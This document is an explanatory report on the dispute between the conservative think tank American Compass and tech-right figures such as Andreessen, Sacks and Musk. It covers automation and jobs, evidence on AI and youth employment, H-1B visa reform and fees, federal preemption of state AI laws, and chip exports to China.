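# American Compass and the tech right: the conservative dispute over technology, workers and AI policy

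## Two conservative views of technology and work

American Compass is a conservative American think tank that judges economic policy by what it does for American workers. Oren Cass, a policy writer with a law degree, founded it in 2020 and is now its chief economist. Chris Griswold is its policy director. The organization counts itself part of the New Right, the conservatives who reject the Republican Party's older free-market program in favor of tariffs, industrial policy and support for workers. Cass calls the older program market fundamentalism, meaning the belief that free markets reliably produce good results by themselves. He objects to it on practical grounds, saying in a talk that "the stuff they were doing on economics did not work," according to Harvard Gazette's *How free-market policymakers got it all wrong for decades* (2024).

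The tech right is a looser group of technology investors and founders who back Republicans and want fast technological progress with little regulation. Its best-known figures are Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI czar and had left that post by June 2026; and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. They share accelerationism, the view that society should speed up technological progress, especially in AI, because the benefits outweigh the harms. But they have no common program, and none of them speaks for the others.

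Since 2023 the two camps have disagreed about skilled immigration, AI regulation, chip exports and the direction of Republican technology policy. Much of the dispute goes back to an old question about what happens to the other workers when a machine lets one person do the work of several.

### The case for acceleration

Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that an economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He argues that technology is the only one of these sources that never runs out, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited.

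Free markets then spread the gains. High prices draw in entrepreneurs, competition brings the prices down, and each fall in price works like a pay raise for everyone who buys the product. Andreessen borrows a figure from the economist William Nordhaus: the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it generates, and the other 98% flows to society. (Much of that 98% reaches people as buyers, though. Someone who has just lost a job gets cheaper goods and has less to buy them with.)

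Andreessen argues that technology raises wages because it raises marginal productivity, the amount that one more worker adds to a firm's output, and employers pay according to that amount. He also argues that a properly free market guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology", for two reasons. The first is that human wants have no limit, so there is always more to produce. The second is comparative advantage, under which even someone who is best at everything does better to spend their time on their most valuable work and buy most things from others.

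If all that is right, delay does harm. He thinks AI could find cures and prevent car crashes, so he believes "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls the deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented a form of murder. His argument holds only if faster deployment saves more people than it kills, and he does not compare the two in the passage.

Andreessen has held this view as AI has improved. In the January 2026 *Marc Andreessen* episode of Lenny's Newsletter, he said AI was arriving just in time to offset shrinking populations and weak productivity. Two months later, he called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs at companies that he said already had far too many employees (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*).

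Sacks makes a similar case about jobs. He expects AI to take over the routine parts of a job and let the worker get more done, according to Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave of unemployment'*. He compares this to farming, where machines reduced the number of farmers without causing lasting mass unemployment. He also argued in August 2025 that models needed people to prompt them, check their output and set their goals (Fortune, 2025). That part of his argument depends on the limits of the models at the time, so it weakens as models improve. By June 2026 he was blaming the heads of AI companies for the public's distrust. Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had begun to back away from their forecasts of massive job loss, but too late to undo the damage.

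Musk, by contrast, forecasts that AI will make money stop mattering, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. Blaze Media's *Universal basic income is a dangerous delusion*, a conservative opinion column, puts him among those reviving universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. Andreessen strongly opposes the idea, writing in his manifesto that such an income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Members of the tech right therefore disagree about whether people will still have jobs, but they share a confidence that faster progress will leave people better off.

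### Automation on conditions

American Compass set out its own view in *For Whom the Machine Toils*, a collection of essays and interviews published on September 24, 2025. Cass's essay in the collection, *Two Cheers for Automation*, argues that Americans automate too little. Productivity has been falling for 50 years in construction and for a decade in manufacturing, he writes. Germany, Sweden, Japan and Korea use robots at far higher rates, and China now installs half of the world's new industrial robots. Cass held a similar view before he founded American Compass. In *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it’s to help you*, Cass (2018) counted on technological progress to bring back broad prosperity.

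Cass withholds the third cheer because higher productivity lets an employer choose between employing fewer workers and producing more. He imagines a device that halves the time it takes to make a widget. A factory that needed two shifts to make 10,000 widgets a day can now drop one shift, or keep both and make 20,000. The device might be a robotic arm, a phone app or a half-hour training session. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but people tend to call only the robotic arm automation and to worry only about it.

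Cass thinks the choice depends mainly on the incentives around the firm. He argues that financialization, the habit of treating a company as an asset for generating cash, has made smaller payrolls a mark of good management. His examples include Wells Fargo, where 20 straight quarters of falling employment counted as a success. Cass writes that blaming technology for bad jobs gives employers "a convenient excuse", and Andreessen uses nearly the same phrase about layoffs. But Andreessen thinks the firms are clearing out people they should never have hired, while Cass thinks their managers have lost interest in growing.

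Cass's other deciding factor is worker power, the ability of workers to bargain over pay, conditions and the use of new technology. He cites the early textile mills, where machines reduced the need for physical strength and owners filled the mills with children, who came to make up half the workforce. Adults got better jobs running larger steam-driven equipment only after labor laws stopped owners from doing this. He also points to the mid-twentieth century, when American unions were at their strongest. Manufacturing productivity grew fast in that period, but output grew faster, so factories added workers while wages rose.

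The history is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Matt Sigelman, a labor-market researcher, points out in the collection's roundtable that America had the world's only intact industrial economy in 1946. That would have created strong demand for American goods with or without unions. Cass himself supplies a counterexample when he notes that digital tools made workers in law, finance and computer programming more productive and employment grew rapidly. Unions have never had much presence in those professions, yet the outcome looks a good deal like the one Andreessen describes.

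Griswold's foreword for American Compass gives the moral side of the argument. Citing a March 2025 speech by Vice President JD Vance, he writes that whether people should welcome a new technology depends on what the economy is for, and he thinks it is partly for providing decent work. He therefore rejects a future in which AI makes work unnecessary and cash transfers replace wages. He thinks this would repeat the mistake of globalization, when policymakers assumed it was acceptable for people to lose their livelihoods as long as someone compensated them. Andreessen rejects a basic income for almost the same reasons, including the belief that people need to be useful. Both men want a future full of jobs, but they disagree about whether free markets will provide it unaided.

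Griswold doubts it, and the remedies in the collection are meant to give workers a say in the decision. Seats on company boards and works councils (standing bodies in which employees and managers discuss workplace changes) would let employees speak up before the firm decides how to use a machine. Marty Manley, another contributor, proposes these as steps that need not wait for a complete rewrite of American labor law. Employee ownership would instead give workers a share of the gains if the machine makes the company more valuable. Under new models of collective bargaining, unions and managers would first look for ways to raise productivity, then divide what they gain.

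Cass also looks to pressure from outside the firm. Tariffs and tighter immigration would make it harder to rely on cheap labor, so employers short of workers would have to train people and buy machines. On this account, worker power speeds up automation, because expensive labor gives employers the best reason to use less of it. Griswold admits that unions have sometimes slowed it down. American longshoremen fought the shipping container in the 1950s and accepted it only after they saw what they stood to gain.

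### Ricardo's stockings

Both camps draw on David Ricardo, the English economist and member of Parliament. Andreessen uses Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, while Griswold's foreword for American Compass opens with Ricardo's change of mind about machinery. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that new machinery could not reduce employment. Two years later, in a new chapter on machinery in his *Principles of Political Economy*, he said that substituting machines for human labor is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

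His example was a stocking trade in which machines let the same labor produce four times as much while demand only doubles. Suppose that 100 workers each make 10 pairs a day, or 1,000 pairs in all. With the new machines each makes 40. Buyers now want 2,000 pairs, and 2,000 divided by 40 is 50, so half the workers are surplus. In general,

workers needed = old workforce × (growth in demand ÷ growth in output per worker).

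Had demand grown fourfold, all 100 would have kept their jobs. Had it grown fivefold, the trade would have needed 125.

What happens to the 50 workers depends on how their employer uses the money that once paid them. Ricardo at first assumed that he would put it into making another product, such as hats, and hire 50 people to do it, so total employment would stay the same and wages would not fall. Ricardo later saw that the employer might have no need to do this, because the machines could maintain his profits without those workers. Cass adds in his essay that the employer might spend the saved wages on machines imported from China, in which case any new jobs would be there.

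Andreessen's answer is that the mill owner and the stocking buyers spend or invest the money they save, and somebody has to produce what they buy. This has often happened, and it is why two centuries of machinery have not left most people idle. But the two principles in the manifesto do not guarantee it. Comparative advantage implies that the 50 can do something useful, but not how much it will pay. Marginal productivity does not guarantee it either, because employers pay for what they can sell. A fifty-first stocking worker could make 40 pairs a day, but nobody would buy them at the going price.

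Andreessen therefore expects the 50 to find new work at wages at least as good in any reasonably free market, whether or not workers are organized. American Compass expects this where firms have reasons to expand and workers have some power. Where firms gain more by shrinking, it expects the same machine to lead to fewer jobs or worse ones.

### Evidence from 2026

The most detailed American figures come from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most susceptible group.

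That is evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment by now, but neither camp made one. Cass wrote in September 2025 that assuming no effect from AI at all "gets one closest to an accurate prediction". He calculated that even if AI made it possible, over 25 years, for half of today's workers to produce everything the whole workforce now does, productivity would grow by only 2.8% a year. But he wrote that technology might become a genuine threat to workers if AI brought annual growth of 10%.

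Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had employment in the exposed jobs kept pace, it would be at 110% of its old level instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19%. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them, and hardly at all through base pay.

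Cass had dismissed the stories about struggling graduates as an older trend that had more to do with colleges than with AI. The Stanford economists' findings partly support him. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and they decline to call AI the proven cause. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, studies by other groups in the United States and Britain have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs. The assumption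 that AI has had no effect looks harder to defend than it did in 2025.

One result comes close to American Compass's thesis. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Cass and Griswold would expect this link between how people use AI and what happens to jobs. But the occupations also differ in many other ways. Customer service may be easier to automate than nursing regardless of who sits on the company's board.

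The finding about hiring also exposes a weakness in the remedies. Board seats, works councils and employee shares give a voice to a firm's current employees, but not to the young people it didn't hire. Current employees might reasonably prefer that the firm save money on recruits rather than on them. Cass's proposal to subsidize employers who hire inexperienced workers fits this problem better than measures that work through current employees.

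In France the pattern is similar but milder. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. But fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that use AI heavily employed no fewer people overall than expected from a comparison with other firms. In Canada, a Statistics Canada study found that young people may be having more trouble finding work, but not necessarily because of AI (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact from AI on the American labor market. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasted this view with Amodei's warnings.

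Employers' expectations vary by survey. Banque de France (2026) reported that euro-area firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth in manufacturing and services, with no clear pattern in construction and trade. Genre and Parpais, using a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, found that firms expected AI to make them more productive over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately. They also expected no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, that matters for Andreessen's argument, in which lower prices are supposed to pass the gains to buyers and increase demand. A stocking mill that quadruples output per worker without cutting its prices sells hardly any more stockings than before, and needs closer to 25 workers than 50.

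Three years of expectations are weak evidence against Andreessen's 300 years of history, and competition may still force the prices down. The French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that research cannot yet determine the total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest. American Compass's own claim has even less support, because these figures sort people by age and occupation and firms by their use of AI, not by whether their workers have power.

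### Objections from inside the collection

In the American Compass roundtable, Cass asked his guests whether it would ever make sense to use regulation to slow AI so that fast change does not hurt people who cannot adapt in time. He drew a comparison with global trade, saying that some economists now think the country should have opened up to it more gradually.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was wary of policy "brakes" on adoption. He said they tend to interlock with other rules until they form a thicket that is "very hard to unwind", and cited nuclear power as the example everyone regrets. He first wanted better data on which occupations AI was changing and whether the people in them could move elsewhere. He thought programmers probably could but was less sure about copywriters. Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, objected that if American companies held back, foreign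 firms would gain ground at the expense of American workers. He pointed to China, which had produced DeepSeek, a rival to American AI models, not long after ChatGPT.

Neither man belongs to the tech right, so the objection is harder to attribute to ideology. It only partly applies to the collection's proposals, which don't limit the pace of technological change. Cass accepted the point and turned to worker power "instead of regulation", and Griswold said that nobody could stop technological change or should try. But workers with the power to bargain over a machine also have some power to delay it. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters union, told Cass that workers may demand a share of the gains as a condition of supporting new technology, and his union has been outspoken about its concerns over self-driving vehicles. The longshoremen's story alone does not show whether such bargaining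 delays technology by a few months or many years.

Griswold's position requires that somebody, whether AI companies, employers, workers or lawmakers, can shift the balance between AI that helps people and AI that replaces them. Clark also questioned how much anyone can, saying that Anthropic had gone back and forth over its own influence because its models are general tools that customers adapt to almost any task. Sigelman thought employers had more control than the AI companies, but he questioned the distinction itself because in his data the jobs with the most automation were also the ones where AI was helping workers most.

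Clark thinks AI's effect on the economy depends largely on how much revenue each dollar of AI spending brings in. If a dollar brings in $5 and the work still needs plenty of people, he expects the economy to stay fairly normal. If it brings in $100 with almost nobody involved, he would consider taxing automation or subsidizing the workers it displaces. Griswold had told him earlier in the conversation that compensating the losers could never work, because it leaves out what a job does for a person's dignity.

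## The dispute over H-1B visas

Cass counts on tighter limits on immigration, among other pressures, to make employers train people and buy machines. Several leading figures of the tech right want to admit more skilled workers. These positions came into conflict at the end of 2024 over the H-1B, a temporary American work visa for jobs that need specialized knowledge.

### The quarrel of December 2024

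On December 22, 2024, a month before taking office, Trump named Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born venture capitalist who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz, as his senior policy adviser on AI. Laura Loomer, an activist who supports Trump, attacked the appointment, and many others joined in, some of them hostile to Indian immigrants in general. Krishnan's critics seized on his reply when Musk asked for ideas about wasteful government spending. He had said that anything to "unlock skilled immigration would be huge".

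Joe Lonsdale, another venture capitalist, defended him, arguing that America needs to recruit the best people to build the best companies. Musk agreed, and said it was a fallacy to think of the economy as a fixed pie, because there is "essentially infinite potential for job and company creation". He compared the country to a professional sports team that has to recruit from outside to keep winning (Hetzner, *Trump’s MAGA base is turning on Elon Musk*, 2024). Musk said he meant only the top 0.1% or so of engineers, but he had also written that he wanted to increase legal immigration "significantly" (quoted in Krikorian, *Where the Tech Right and Restrictionists Can Agree*, 2024).

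The columnist Ann Coulter answered that American workers can leave a company and H-1B workers can't. Nicole Shanahan, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s former running mate, called the tech companies' use of cheap labor predatory. Vivek Ramaswamy, the biotech entrepreneur whom Trump had picked to cut government spending alongside Musk, accused the critics of "wallowing in victimhood". He told Americans to watch less television and read more books if they wanted to compete for technical jobs. Yet in 2023 he had called the visa a form of indentured servitude and promised to gut it, and he said he still stood by that.

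Trump sided with Musk, telling the New York Post on December 28 that he had always liked the visas. His voters were less enthusiastic. Krikorian, who favors lower immigration, cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which 73% of Republicans also wanted less immigration.

### Scarce talent and American workers

At its best, the tech right's argument runs like this. A few people are far better than everyone else at designing chips or AI systems, and no country can train more of them on demand. If they come to America, they start companies or strengthen existing ones, and those companies hire Americans too. A foreign engineer therefore doesn't use up one of a fixed number of jobs. (Andreessen says much the same about machines.)

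Good evidence supports parts of this. CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, from a Washington think tank outside the tech right, cites a 2010 paper in which 10% more H-1B admissions raised total invention by up to 2%. Immigrants founded or co-founded more than half of America's private startups worth at least $1 billion. The government has also handed out most H-1B visas by lottery, so researchers can compare similar firms that won and lost, much as in an experiment. The winners had faster job growth and higher productivity. Some of their growth may have come at the losers' expense, though, so the gain to the whole economy could be smaller.

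Firms that can't get an H-1B visa for a worker may hire someone abroad instead of an American. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinationals hired 0.4 people abroad for each rejected application, and the most global firms hired 0.9.

Cass replied for American Compass in *The H-1B Fight Is About So Much More*. He found little to argue about in the design of the visa, because one side was defending world-class talent, the other was attacking cheap entry-level outsourcing, and almost nobody disagreed with either. Ramaswamy wanted to replace the lottery with selection on merit and to let workers leave their sponsor. Cass thought this differed little from American Compass's own proposal to award visas only to the jobs with the highest wages. But American Compass also wanted to phase the H-1B down as part of a move to skills-based immigration, while Ramaswamy wanted a simpler and faster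 route for the best candidates, so they could still disagree about how many visas to give.

Cass objected mainly to what he saw as disdain for American workers. Krishnan's first idea for a more efficient government was to bring in more foreign workers. Lonsdale promised high living standards, generous government services and a strong military, which Cass summed up as "consumption, redistribution, and empire". Cass asked why, if the potential for new jobs really is infinite, these founders couldn't create some that they could hire Americans for.

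The charge of disdain fits Ramaswamy's remarks about television better than it fits Lonsdale's, since a high standard of living normally includes good wages. A founder could answer Cass's question by saying that the jobs for Americans depend on first hiring a specialist who is hard to find. Whether that fairly describes the H-1B depends on who gets the visas and what they earn.

### How the visa works

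Congress created the H-1B visa in 1990 and now caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Universities, their affiliated nonprofits and government research organizations are exempt from the cap. A visa lasts three years, and the employer can renew it for three more. About 680,000 people were working on H-1Bs in fiscal year 2024, according to *Fix the H-1B Visa Program*, a policy brief American Compass published in March 2026 (Kishi, 2026).

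H-1B workers can change jobs, but only if the new employer sponsors them. George Borjas, a Harvard economist, found that 9.4% of them switch jobs in a year, while comparable Americans leave their employers at a rate of 20–25%. A worker who can't easily leave has less power to ask for a raise. Employers generally don't have to advertise a job to Americans before hiring an H-1B worker for it.

The law requires employers to pay H-1B workers the "prevailing wage", the going rate for that occupation in that area. Since 2005 the Labor Department has used four wage levels, from Level I for beginners to Level IV for the most experienced, set at about the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of local pay. About 83% of people doing the same work nearby earn more than a Level I wage.

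Kishi objects that two of the four wage levels are below the median, so an employer can obey the law and still pay less than the typical American earns. Paola Sapienza and Amy Nice, whose work the Hoover Institution summarizes, reply that the median includes people with twenty years' experience, so a beginner of any nationality would earn less. Finding out whether the visa makes workers cheaper requires comparing people of similar age, education and occupation.

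Many of the visas go to outsourcing firms, which supply contract workers to other companies and don't resemble the sports team in Musk's comparison. In fiscal year 2022, 30 employers received about 40% of the new visas under the cap, and 13 of those employers were outsourcing firms. At Disney and Southern California Edison, American workers had to train their foreign replacements. Kishi admits that nobody knows how common this is nationally.

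### Lottery or ranking

Applications usually far exceed the cap. Until 2026 the government chose among them at random, so a company hiring for a rare skill had the same odds as an outsourcing firm filling an entry-level job.

In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) switched to a lottery weighted by wage level. A worker at Level I gets one entry, and workers at Levels II, III and IV get two, three and four. But the levels compare wages only within an occupation. In an example from Jeremy Neufeld of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, an entry-level AI researcher offered $280,000 is at Level I, while an experienced acupuncturist earning $40,000 may be at Level IV.

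American Compass would drop both the lottery and the wage levels. DHS would rank job offers by actual pay, adjusted for local differences, and award visas from the highest offer down until they ran out.

| Method | $280,000 researcher (Level I) | $40,000 acupuncturist (Level IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Random lottery, before 2026 | one entry | one entry |
| Weighted lottery, since February 2026 | one entry | four entries |
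| Ranking by pay, as American Compass proposes | near the front | near the back |

Kishi adds that a firm can make up for poor odds by registering more workers, since four Level I workers together get as many entries as one Level IV worker. Neufeld calculated that large outsourcing firms would get about 8% more visas under the weighted lottery than under the random one.

Large IT outsourcing companies did not swamp the lottery in its first season. They submitted 2,055 registrations for fiscal year 2027, down from 24,946, according to administration figures in Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). These figures count registrations rather than visas. A new $100,000 fee was also in force that season, so the lottery may explain little of the drop.

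Ranking applicants by pay also has drawbacks. CSIS warns that without an adjustment for occupation, industries such as finance and biotech could take most of the visas, leaving fewer for schools and regional hospitals. DHS kept some chance of selection at every wage level because a strict ranking would shut out most beginners. But if Musk wants only the top 0.1% of engineers, American Compass's system should suit him better than either lottery, because employers will presumably pay those engineers the most.

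The first Trump administration wrote a rule in 2021 to rank applicants by wage level. A court threw it out because the acting secretary who signed it lacked the authority to do so. The court did not decide whether the law allows such a ranking.

### Are H-1B workers cheaper?

Borjas estimated that H-1B workers earn 16% less than comparable Americans, which saves an employer nearly $100,000 over six years. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, replied that he had compared wages from different periods without accounting for inflation. When they corrected this and other errors, the gap fell to roughly 5%.

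*Competing Visions of H-1B Reform*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that Michael Clemens of Johns Hopkins University put the gap at 6%. He also objected to the mismatched years, and argued that Borjas defined local labor markets too narrowly and didn't account for Americans' longer time in their jobs. The two critiques overlap, so they aren't fully independent, but a gap of 5 or 6% now looks more likely than 16%.

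Kishi reports the correction in a footnote and correctly answers that a gap remains, which gives employers some reason to prefer visa holders. But the brief defends the $100,000 fee as a way to cancel the employer's savings, so the size of the gap matters. If the gap is a third as large, the employer saves about $33,000 over six years, and the fee is three times what is needed to cancel those savings.

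Low pay for visa holders would not by itself prove that Americans earn less. CSIS reports research in which native workers' wages rose. Agostina Brinatti's study of the 2017 tightening of H-1B policy, which the Hoover Institution also summarizes, partly supports both sides. American computer scientists got modest raises, but many of the foreign workers went to Canadian firms, which then competed with American ones, and overall employment in the United States shrank. In this case, the labor scarcity that Cass welcomes seems to have moved some work to Canada.

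It is too early to judge the latest restrictions in the same way. Unemployment among recent college graduates fell only from 5.8% in September 2025 to 5.7% in June 2026, but the first workers chosen in the weighted lottery could not start until October.

### The $100,000 fee

Nine months after saying he had always liked H-1B visas, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions. In his proclamation of September 19, 2025, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, he said that employers had deliberately exploited the program to replace Americans with lower-paid workers.

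The fee applies mainly to workers who need a visa from abroad. It does not cover people already in the country who switch to an H-1B from another visa, such as a student visa. Neufeld estimates that these people account for about 80% of registrations under the cap. Outsourcing firms can also bring workers in on L visas, which let multinationals transfer their own staff, and switch them to H-1Bs later. American Compass wants DHS to charge the fee for these switches too, and to review whether the fee is still necessary once a ranking by pay is working.

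By September 2026 the government had approved just over 700 petitions for which the fee was paid, raising about $70 million. Borjas had estimated that a fee set to maximize revenue would raise at least $5 billion. The gap is surely due in part to employers avoiding the fee by choosing someone already in the country. Among employers exempt from the cap, initial petitions for workers abroad fell by 91% in the first eight months, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). Those employers include universities, but not the outsourcing firms that American Compass complains about.

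The brief also proposes that Congress require employers to post each job publicly, with its pay, before they petition for a foreign worker. The proposals would ban petitions from employers who lay off similar American workers within 180 days before or after filing, and would make the clients of outsourcing firms liable as well. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, have repeatedly introduced a bill with similar provisions since 2007, but it has not become law.

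The brief attributes H-1B workers' low pay largely to their inability to change jobs, but none of its recommendations would make changing jobs easier. Ramaswamy wanted to end the tie to one employer, and CSIS and Clemens also favor more mobility. Greater mobility would help American workers by making visa holders harder to underpay, and it fits rather well with American Compass's general belief in worker power. The administration is moving the other way, with a proposal to abolish the 60-day period during which some temporary workers may stay in the country after losing a job.

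### Courts and pending rules

Federal judges have disagreed about the fee. Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it in December 2025 in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, Fortune (2025) reported. An appeals court heard the Chamber's appeal in March 2026. On June 8, Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck the policy down in a suit by 20 states. He held that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorized and that the agencies had skipped the required public comment, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The fee briefly took effect again during the government's appeal, until the First Circuit refused on July 24 to suspend Sorokin's ruling, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports.

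A California judge has also vacated the agencies' policies for implementing the fee, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. In late October, employers and workers were still asking a California court for a final ruling, while the government wanted to wait for an appeals court (IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026)). Trump had extended the proclamation to September 2027, even though the government could not enforce it.

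DHS has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee on petitions under the cap. According to Legal 500, this fee would apply whether or not the worker is abroad, so it would close most of the loophole that American Compass identified. A formal rule with public comment would answer one of Sorokin's objections, but not necessarily the objection about taxation.

The Labor Department wants to raise the wage floor for entry-level workers from the 17th percentile to the 34th. The rule had reached its final White House review by November 12, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026). In August, DHS sent the White House a wider overhaul of the H-1B visa, but its contents were still secret when IANS reported on it in *US prepares wider overhaul of H-1B visas* (2026).

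The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may not help employers much. Immigration lawyers expected more scrutiny of Trump's restrictions but no quick relief, according to Business Standard's *US midterm results unlikely to bring immediate H-1B visa relief* (2026). Mullick (2026), in *H-1B visa program faces an uphill battle in the next Congress*, reports growing opposition to the visa and links this opposition partly to AI-related layoffs.

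## AI regulation and chip exports

As AI czar, Sacks promoted two policies that many other Republicans opposed. He wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and to let American companies sell some advanced chips to China. American Compass fought him on the chip sales, while others on the right opposed overriding state laws.

### State AI laws

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package, as Compact's *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism* recounts. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law.

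Senators cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws that were not specifically about AI. They also made it a condition of new federal broadband money, so a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. On July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Supporters of preemption point first to the number of state laws. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. An AI company usually sells the same model everywhere, so conflicting rules would force it to build different versions or follow the strictest state. CSIS opposes Trump's approach but partly agrees with this argument, because differing state privacy laws already burden companies, especially small ones.

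Supporters also feared that California would in effect set the rules for the whole country, and that state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Trump said companies could forget about building in America if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*.

Sacks pushed for preemption inside the White House. Andreessen's firm, a16z, took a milder position than the House had. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a September 2025 paper by two of the firm's policy staff, argued that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud or discrimination. It rejected both the view that states should stay out of AI entirely and the view that they should take the lead.

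Conservative opponents replied that Congress had nothing to put in place of the state laws. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, Cochrane (2025) warned in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* that the moratorium would sideline the states just as AI began to upend society. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Congress has usually supplied a federal rule when it preempted state law. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the moratorium would have preempted state law and "replaced it with nothing".

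The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, also used California as an argument against the Senate's version. California has a budget of $325 billion and could afford to give up the broadband money and keep regulating, while a small Republican state with a budget of $4 billion could not. This objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to the House's version, which bound every state alike.

It is also unclear how much harm the state laws do. CSIS found little evidence that they had slowed AI development so far, although it expects conflicting rules to become a bigger problem. The Institute for Family Studies reviewed state laws in April 2026 and concluded in *Patchwork or Consensus* that they were not the dire patchwork the administration described. These findings weaken the case for blocking state laws immediately, but a single national standard could still be a good idea.

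In late 2025 Trump tried again and failed, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress reliably passes. Reason (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Republican opponents included Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley.

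Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also directed the commerce secretary to identify conflicting state laws and set conditions on the remaining broadband funds. The administration said it would not seek to preempt state laws on children's safety or data centers, among other subjects.

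Populists had offered the White House two drafts of their own that week, without success. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president. CSIS also criticized the lack of federal rules, but more calmly, noting that the order targets state laws now and promises a national law later, while Congress has worked on a comprehensive privacy law for more than 20 years without passing one.

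The White House sent Congress a legislative framework for AI in March 2026. In *Big Headlines, Modest Impact*, an analysis for a law firm, Farmer, Brigagliano and Kubik (2026) write that the framework might wipe out the patchwork of state AI laws "but not replace it with much".

A draft bill in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did more to answer the populists' objection. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and, in return, bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group still thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

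Preemption was still in dispute at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the group was arguing that neither could erase state AI laws. Londono wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), that the Congress elected that month may want stricter regulation than Trump will sign.

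American Compass appears to have taken no formal position on preemption, and Bannon and Hawley don't speak for it. It wants a national strategy for competing with China, so it might well prefer one federal rule. But it also distrusts markets left to themselves, which is a reason to keep state laws until a federal rule exists.

### American buyers first

Sacks failed to get preemption into the 2025 defense bill, but he won a second fight over the same bill, about chips.

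Companies use advanced AI chips, many of them designed by Nvidia, to train and run AI models. The United States has limited sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a weaker chip that fell just under the limits. The Trump administration said in April 2025 that it would ban the H20, then reversed itself a few months later.

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate put into its version of the defense bill, would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Before shipping these chips to China or another "country of concern", a company would have had to certify that the shipment would not create a backlog for American customers or reduce production capacity for them. The act would have put no limits on sales to allies.

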